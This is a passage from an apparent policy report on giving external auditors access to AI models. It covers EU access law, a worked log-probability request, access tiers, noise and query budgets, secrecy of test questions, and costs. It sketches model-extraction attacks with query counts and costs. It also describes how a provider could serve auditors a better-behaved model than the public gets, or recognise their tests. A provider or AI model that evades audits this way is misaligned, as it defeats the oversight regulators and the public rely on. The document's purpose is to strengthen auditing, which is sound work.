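Vetted access suits a different set of audit questions. A researcher could request the history of ChatGPT's system prompts, the dates OpenAI switched models, how often filters block answers in each language, or the results of A/B tests. OpenAI probably keeps records of all of these, and several resemble examples in the delegated act. They would help an auditor who has found a change in ChatGPT's behaviour determine whether the prompt, the model or a filter caused it.

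### Records and running models

Platform researchers usually ask for existing data, such as a year of deleted posts, which the company can copy once, remove names from and hand over. AI auditors need access to a running model, with a particular version, prompt and settings, because the answers they want haven't been generated yet. They may not have written their questions when they ask for access, and they choose later questions after seeing the first answers.

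Auditing a model raises fewer privacy problems than studying a platform. Many of Article 40's safeguards exist mainly to protect privacy, because a platform's records are about real people. An auditor who sends invented questions and receives log probabilities for the answers handles almost no personal data, so the remaining concerns are security and trade secrets.

Other problems are harder with models than with data. A company may replace a model while a regulator considers the application, whereas a set of old posts stays the same. An auditor's access also ends when the company switches off the endpoint, while a dataset can support research for years after its delivery. Finally, the company has to fulfil requests under Article 40(4), so it always knows about them. It could leave something out of old records, but it would be harder to fake records of better behaviour. With a running model,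 it could serve the researchers a different version from the one the public uses.

The word "data" may be the biggest legal obstacle. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) finds that neither the Digital Services Act nor its delegated act defines the word, and that platforms read it narrowly, as predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised numbers. That reading would exclude a log probability that a company hasn't stored. The EU's AI Act avoids this dispute by mentioning access through APIs, but only for the Commission and its experts.

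### A request for log probabilities, step by step

Suppose a university team wants to know whether ChatGPT search gives women less urgent medical advice than men. The team has written 500 descriptions of symptoms, each in two versions that differ only in the patient's sex. For each version, they ask ChatGPT whether the patient should go to hospital today and instruct it to use "yes" or "no" as the first word of its answer. They want the log probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens from one named model version.

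This example assumes that this version answers without reasoning first, because auditors can learn much less from the log probabilities of models that reason. Log probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the team plans to send each question ten times, for a total of 10,000 queries. The answers also depend on the web pages that ChatGPT finds, so OpenAI would have to supply the same saved search results for both versions of a question.

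OpenAI runs ChatGPT in the EU through an Irish company, so Coimisiún na Meán would presumably decide on the team's application. The team could easily name relevant risks, since the Act covers both public health and fundamental rights, but it would find it harder to show that it needs log probabilities.

By the earlier arithmetic, detecting an average gap of one percentage point would take at most about 78,000 text answers across all the questions. The regulator could reasonably tell the team to collect those instead. But finding out which of the 500 descriptions had a one-point gap could take 78,000 answers for each, or 39 million in total. The application should therefore explain why the results for individual descriptions matter, for example because women might get worse advice only about heart attacks.

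The regulator has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks. If OpenAI moved that fast, the version named in the application would disappear halfway through the assessment, and the delegated act doesn't specifically require a company to keep a model running while an application is pending. As a fallback, the team could request "the version that serves most EU users on the day access begins". They could then study the current service, but couldn't confirm an earlier finding about the old version.

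OpenAI could object that log probabilities would help others copy its model or extract its parameters. The regulator would have to consider how likely and serious that harm was, and whether the conditions of access already prevented it. The objection looks weak for such a small request, because the published extraction attacks needed logit bias, which the team hasn't requested, and 10,000 one-word answers would be a poor training set for a competitor.

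OpenAI's better argument would be that it doesn't have the data. The delegated act accepts "the non-existence of the requested data" as a possible reason. The team could reply that the model calculates these probabilities every time it answers, and that the delegated act allows forms of access that a company has to set up. OpenAI might answer that making it run a new experiment on invented patients would stretch the text. Under the current wording, OpenAI would probably win.

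OpenAI would still have to propose an alternative that served the research. It could offer the results of its own bias tests, which are existing records, or run the team's questions itself and give the team the numbers. The second option would provide nearly everything the team wanted, but the team couldn't choose new questions after seeing the first results.

If the two sides went through every stage, the time limits would add up as follows.

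| Stage | Time limit | Weeks since the application |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator decides on the application | 80 working days | 16 |
| OpenAI requests changes | 15 days | 18 |
| The regulator decides on the changes | 15 days | 20 |
| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days | 21 |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 25 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 33 |

This leaves out public holidays, extensions and lawsuits. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, points out that a company that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may also have to challenge the request under Irish broadcasting law.

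The regulator could require the team to work in a secure environment, with individual logins and a record of every query. If OpenAI ran that environment, it could read the questions before any results were published and recognise them later. Having a third party run it would reduce this risk, but the team would still have to send its questions to OpenAI's model. The regulator also publishes a summary of each request, so the team should describe the kind of question in that summary and leave out the wording.

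With the data, OpenAI would have to provide the documentation needed to understand it, which should include the exact model version, any changes during the test, and whether OpenAI calculated the log probabilities before or after applying temperature. The team should then check the data against the public service. For a few descriptions, they could collect 1,000 text answers each from ordinary ChatGPT accounts, enough to estimate the rate of "yes" to within about three percentage points. A larger mismatch would suggest that the special endpoint differed from the public service, though different search results could also explain it.

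### Which parts would work for AI auditors

Article 40(4) improves on most of the AI agreements in the previous section by not letting the company choose who examines it. An AI access law could also copy the rule that a company has to offer an alternative when it objects to a request. For example, if OpenAI refused to provide log probabilities for 10,000 queries, it might have to fund enough text queries to answer the auditor's question.

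The law would have to grant the ability to query a model, instead of access to "data", and list the settings auditors could use. It would also need a much faster procedure. A regulator could approve a team and a type of test once, then let the team repeat the test on each new version without another application. Providers could fairly ask for limits on the number of queries and the settings, and for a new review if the team wanted to exceed those limits.

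X's use of three part-time reviewers shows the risk of relying on a legal duty alone. The Commission did not fine X until December 2025 for breaking a rule that had applied since 2023, and an AI provider could release several generations of models in that time. Auditors would therefore still need the equivalent of scraping, which is permission to test the public service with their own software without risking their accounts.

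## How could auditors be given more than the public?

A provider can withhold log probabilities from the public but return them to approved auditors. The arrangement has to give auditors what their tests require while limiting what a competitor or thief could learn through the same channel. It also has to protect the auditors, because every question they send goes to the company they are testing.

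### What researchers used, and what they wanted

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 researchers about the access they needed and recorded how researchers had used models in 66 AI safety papers. The table shows how each paper's researchers accessed the models they studied.

| Research area | Papers | Own organisation's model | Through an API | Downloaded model | Mixture | Access used heavily, besides sampling |
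|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Further training; related models of different sizes |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Related models of different sizes |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | Reading and changing internal activity |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Output probabilities; further training |

These counts reflect what people did with the access they had, so they probably understate what people wanted. Company researchers used their own organisation's models in 26 of 37 papers, while academics did so in one of 18. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access had been a major factor in which projects they pursued.

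The interviewees thought sampling through an ordinary API was enough for a lot of useful evaluation work, provided they could automate it. Some warned that statistically significant results were expensive, and that evaluating more capable models might require deeper access. The interviews took place before reasoning models made each answer more expensive.

Missing information also led researchers to wrong conclusions. The writer janus attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned that the model had not received that training.

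Bucknall and Trager recommended that providers build a "research API" with five features: more information about each model, logits and sampling controls, versions that stay available, the ability to train models further, and access to families of related models. They left out access to internal activity because they considered it too sensitive and the methods that used it immature. Trusted researchers would get more access than others, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified.

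### What current programmes unlock

Since then, providers have mostly given approved testers cheaper queries or weaker safeguards. Bucknall and Trager mention that OpenAI already had a programme that subsidised queries for researchers. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards from Claude Mythos 5 but released it only to a few trusted partners. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government testers several versions of their safety classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores and known weaknesses. In recent pilots, OpenAI has also given some assessors access to its models' raw reasoning.

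None of these programmes has publicly promised log probabilities or prefilling, and even organisations that Anthropic verifies for Claude Mythos 5.2 get the same restricted controls as the public. The programmes are more useful for testing what a model can do without its filters than for measuring small differences or rare answers.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for external tests of dangerous capabilities, to show what "appropriate" access could mean under the EU's Code of Practice. Each level includes everything in the one before.

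| Level | What the auditor can send and see | Other access | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text answers, full reasoning, system prompt; filters on or off | A version without training to refuse; earlier training checkpoints; an outline of the training data | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Log probabilities, sampling controls, the filters' verdicts | Further training on the auditor's data; the company's own test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
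| AL3 | All logits | Internal activity, gradients, custom training methods, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues consider black-box access compatible with strong security. They warn that with grey-box access, auditors could use log probabilities to work out a model's architecture, and leaked records of successful attacks on its filters could help criminals. White-box access carries the largest risk because an auditor might reconstruct parameters or even the weights. The provider can reduce that risk by running the auditor's analysis on its own servers.

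This ranking works for trade secrets but not for misuse. AL1 includes a model without filters or refusal training, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to plan a cyberattack. The public model's log probabilities, which belong to AL2, would be much less useful to that person. A provider could therefore reasonably give log probabilities to more auditors than it trusts with an unfiltered model. Charnock and colleagues allow such mixtures and describe AL2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. Their proposal doesn't list seeds, logit bias, prefilling or scoring, so an auditor who needs them would have to request them separately.

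### Designing an auditor's interface

Providers can limit each feature in several ways, and can combine most of the designs below.

| Design | Audits that still work | Audits that suffer | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for approved auditors | Any that the chosen features allow | Secret checks, because the provider knows who is asking | Whatever those features reveal |
| One log probability for each token the model writes | Identity checks against a trusted copy; confidence in the answer given | Measuring answers the model didn't give | Very little about the model's parameters |
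| Rounded or noisy log probabilities | Average gaps between groups; calibration | Detecting tiny changes; scoring long texts | Exact values, if repeated queries average out the noise |
| A service that returns only a statistic | Tests for training on a benchmark; average gaps | Exploring the data; finding which question caused a result | Single values, if batches overlap |
| A query budget | Tests with a planned sample size | Open-ended searches | As much as the budget allows |
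| A secure computing environment | Potentially almost any, including white-box tests | Tests too large or complex for the environment | Whatever people remember or the results reveal |
| A frozen model version | Repeats of old tests | Tests of the current service | Weaknesses that later versions fixed |

An API key is a secret code that identifies an account. With separate keys, a provider can switch on log probabilities for one university and prefilling for another. This protects the provider only if it chooses the key holders well, so the other designs limit what a careless or dishonest holder could take.

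Returning one log probability per token keeps the screening signal that Kim and Lee found useful for recognising modified copies, and makes parameter extraction very slow. For a model with a hidden width of 4,096, the attack needs values for more than 4,096 tokens in each of more than 4,096 contexts, or about 17 million values in total. If the model chooses the tokens, an attacker could wait an extremely long time for the unlikely ones to appear.

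Scoring is riskier because the attacker chooses the text and can go through the vocabulary one token at a time. If Anthropic offered scoring at Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, scoring 17 million texts of ten tokens each would cost about $1,300. That would deter few attackers, so a provider that offers scoring needs to limit the number of queries.

Noise can protect the provider while moderately increasing the auditor's work. In the earlier hiring example, the gap between the two applicants is about 0.02 in log probability. If the provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value, the auditor needs about 800 queries to measure the gap instead of two. That is still far fewer than the 78,000 needed with text answers.

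Attackers can average out noise too. To prevent this, the provider can add the same noise each time a query is repeated, so that repeating it reveals nothing new. The auditor can then measure the average gap across many pairs of applications, but not the exact gap for one pair. The provider would have to attack its own endpoint to find out how much noise is enough.

Noise distorts the scores of long texts more because the errors accumulate. Over 5,000 tokens of reasoning, independent noise of 0.1 per token grows to about 7 in the total, so the estimated probability of the whole text would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1,000, which would make importance sampling unusable. On a 20-token sentence, the error would typically be a little over 50%.

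### Returning only the result

An auditor often needs a single number calculated from thousands of log probabilities. The benchmark-order test for training data, for example, needs only a comparison between the benchmark's published order and shuffled versions. A scoring service could run the test inside the provider's system and return the result without revealing individual scores.

The service would still need rules about overlapping requests. Suppose an auditor submits 100 texts and learns that their average log probability is −12.00. They add one text and the average becomes −12.05. They can then multiply each average by its number of texts and subtract to get the added text's exact log probability, −17.05. The provider can prevent this by refusing batches that differ by only a few texts, or by adding a little noise to each result.

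A service like this protects the provider better than the auditor. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) discusses an earlier proposal for a "flexible query API" that could run many kinds of audit on a private model. The provider would have to view and approve all the auditor's code, so it would learn how the test worked before it began. The provider could also return a false result. Auditors could check some results by sampling answers from the public model, but not those that depend on texts the model almost never writes.

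### Budgets, sealed computers and old versions

A budget of one million queries would block the 17-million-query attack and still let an auditor measure a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers to within about 20%. But it would also allow more answers than the roughly 800,000 texts that DeepSeek used to train smaller models to reason. A competitor needs answers to many different questions, while an auditor can ask a few questions thousands of times, so the provider could set a low limit on different questions and a much higher one on repeats. A limit of 10,000 different questions would have been enough for the 7,725 reworded requests that Angell and colleagues tested.

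Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on queries may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. An auditor should therefore calculate the sample size it needs and agree on the budget before testing starts.

One kind of secure computing environment uses an enclave, a sealed area of a processor, to hide the provider's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the provider. Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration that could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, though not its weights. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

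Frozen versions let auditors repeat a test after the provider has moved its customers to a newer model. The provider has to keep the old model's serving software and settings as well as its weights. It can restrict the old model to auditors, so that the public isn't exposed to weaknesses fixed in the newer one.

### Keeping the questions secret

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a provider trains a model on them, a good score no longer shows that the model can handle new questions. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues call the conflict between auditors' and providers' needs a problem of "mutual privacy", because each side wants to see information that the other wants to hide. For instance, the provider may want to watch the auditor's queries to check that they stay within the agreed limits.

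The provider can also learn from the auditor's methods. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised an emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and polluted more the rest of the time. An AI company wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

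Data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 is a reasonable security measure that can conflict with an audit. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days because it can detect some misuse only by looking across many requests. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic promises not to train on this material without the customer's permission, but says it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. An auditor who sends dangerous requests is more likely than most customers to trigger a flag.

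ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs tests of abstract reasoning, requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain its data. It still calls its main test set "Semi-Private" because sending the questions through companies' APIs could gradually leak them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize declined in June 2026 to run its private tests on Claude Fable 5 because of the retention rule. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so the two sides evidently resolved the issue.

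Anthropic now lets eligible customers use the Fable models without data retention for their own internal business applications, for a limited time. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from companies with sensitive information. Retention remains the default, and an outside audit may not count as an internal business application.

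Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. Auditors would then hold the stored questions themselves, but Anthropic's automated monitoring would still examine them. No storage arrangement completely solves the problem while the model runs on the provider's ordinary servers. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify a promise not to keep data.

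Auditors can limit the damage from leaked questions by holding some back. They could split 1,000 questions in half and send only one half to the current model. When the next version comes out, they send it both halves. If it passes 90% of the questions sent earlier and 80% of those held back, the gap is more than four standard errors, which suggests that the earlier questions leaked into training. The auditor should split the questions at random, so that neither half is easier.

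Keeping only the answers secret protects some tests. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes plans for a separate set of 50 problems that OpenAI would receive without the solutions. Withholding the solutions works less well once AI can solve the problems, because the provider can then produce the solutions itself. It doesn't help an auditor who tests whether a model gives dangerous instructions, because that auditor needs to hide the questions.

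A neutral organisation could instead see both the auditor's and the provider's secrets and tell each side only what it needs to know. For example, it could confirm that the auditor had kept to the agreed subjects without showing the provider the questions. Everyone would have to trust this intermediary, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that providers may resist giving up control to it.

There is also a case for telling the provider more about the auditor's methods. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could instead give evaluators more information and access. The auditor could also share its methods after collecting the results, which would let Anthropic point out mistakes without giving it a chance to prepare the model.

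### Is the auditor testing the public's model?

A provider could easily use a special interface to serve auditors a better-behaved model than everyone else gets, so auditors still need to compare the answers they get there with those from ordinary customer accounts. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identification code, which could show that two endpoints serve the same version without revealing anything about its design. The codes would make the comparison easier to interpret, but auditors would still need to make it because a dishonest provider could attach the same code to two different models.

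Sometimes the special endpoint is meant to differ from the public one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on difficult science questions, neither of which measures Fable alone on all the questions. The score was 93% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filters had declined, and 56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

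An endpoint without filters would allow that, but its results would not describe what ordinary users receive. An auditor with a special interface should publish the filtered and unfiltered results separately and date each set, because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time.

### What a stolen key would open

The more organisations have special access, the more likely one of them is to lose a key. If 50 auditors each had a 1% chance of losing theirs in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 40%. A provider should therefore assume that a leak will happen and limit what any one key can do.

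A query budget provides most of the protection needed when auditors get log probabilities from the public model. A thief who stole a key with a total budget of one million queries would need about 16 more such keys to complete the extraction attack described above. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each evaluator's role requires, and records of what each account does. These measures would limit how long a thief has and which features they can use.

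A budget protects much less when a key gives access to an unfiltered model, because even one answer could help someone carry out an attack. Auditors should use such a model only in a secure environment or at the provider's offices. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the preferred format but thought it was not yet feasible. OpenAI's recent pilots suggest that it is now practical for at least a few organisations.

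Anthropic already accepts some risk from leaked keys by giving verified organisations a model with fewer safeguards. That risk is therefore a weak reason to deny the same organisations prefilling, which mainly helps people get round safeguards. It is a better reason to restrict detailed log probabilities, since a competitor could use them to copy the model.

### What it would cost

At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a million answers of 300 tokens cost $12,000. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, the cost rises to $52,000. ARC Prize limits each run to $10,000, which would buy about 190,000 of the longer answers, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 64,000 answers. A provider that gave 20 auditors a million of the longer answers each would forgo about $1 million at list prices, though its own costs are presumably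 lower.

Returning log probabilities should add little to the computing bill, because the model calculates them anyway. Sealed processors may also be affordable, given how little they slowed the small model in Cai and colleagues' test. Charnock and colleagues worry more about staff, because the people who know how to set up secure access may not have time to do it. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards to shorten negotiations.

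Keeping an old model running could be one of the larger expenses. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs 16 processors at $3 an hour each, though a frontier model may need many more. Keeping it available all year would cost about $420,000. If auditors agreed to run their tests at the same time, the provider could store the model and run it for one week each quarter, for about $32,000 a year.
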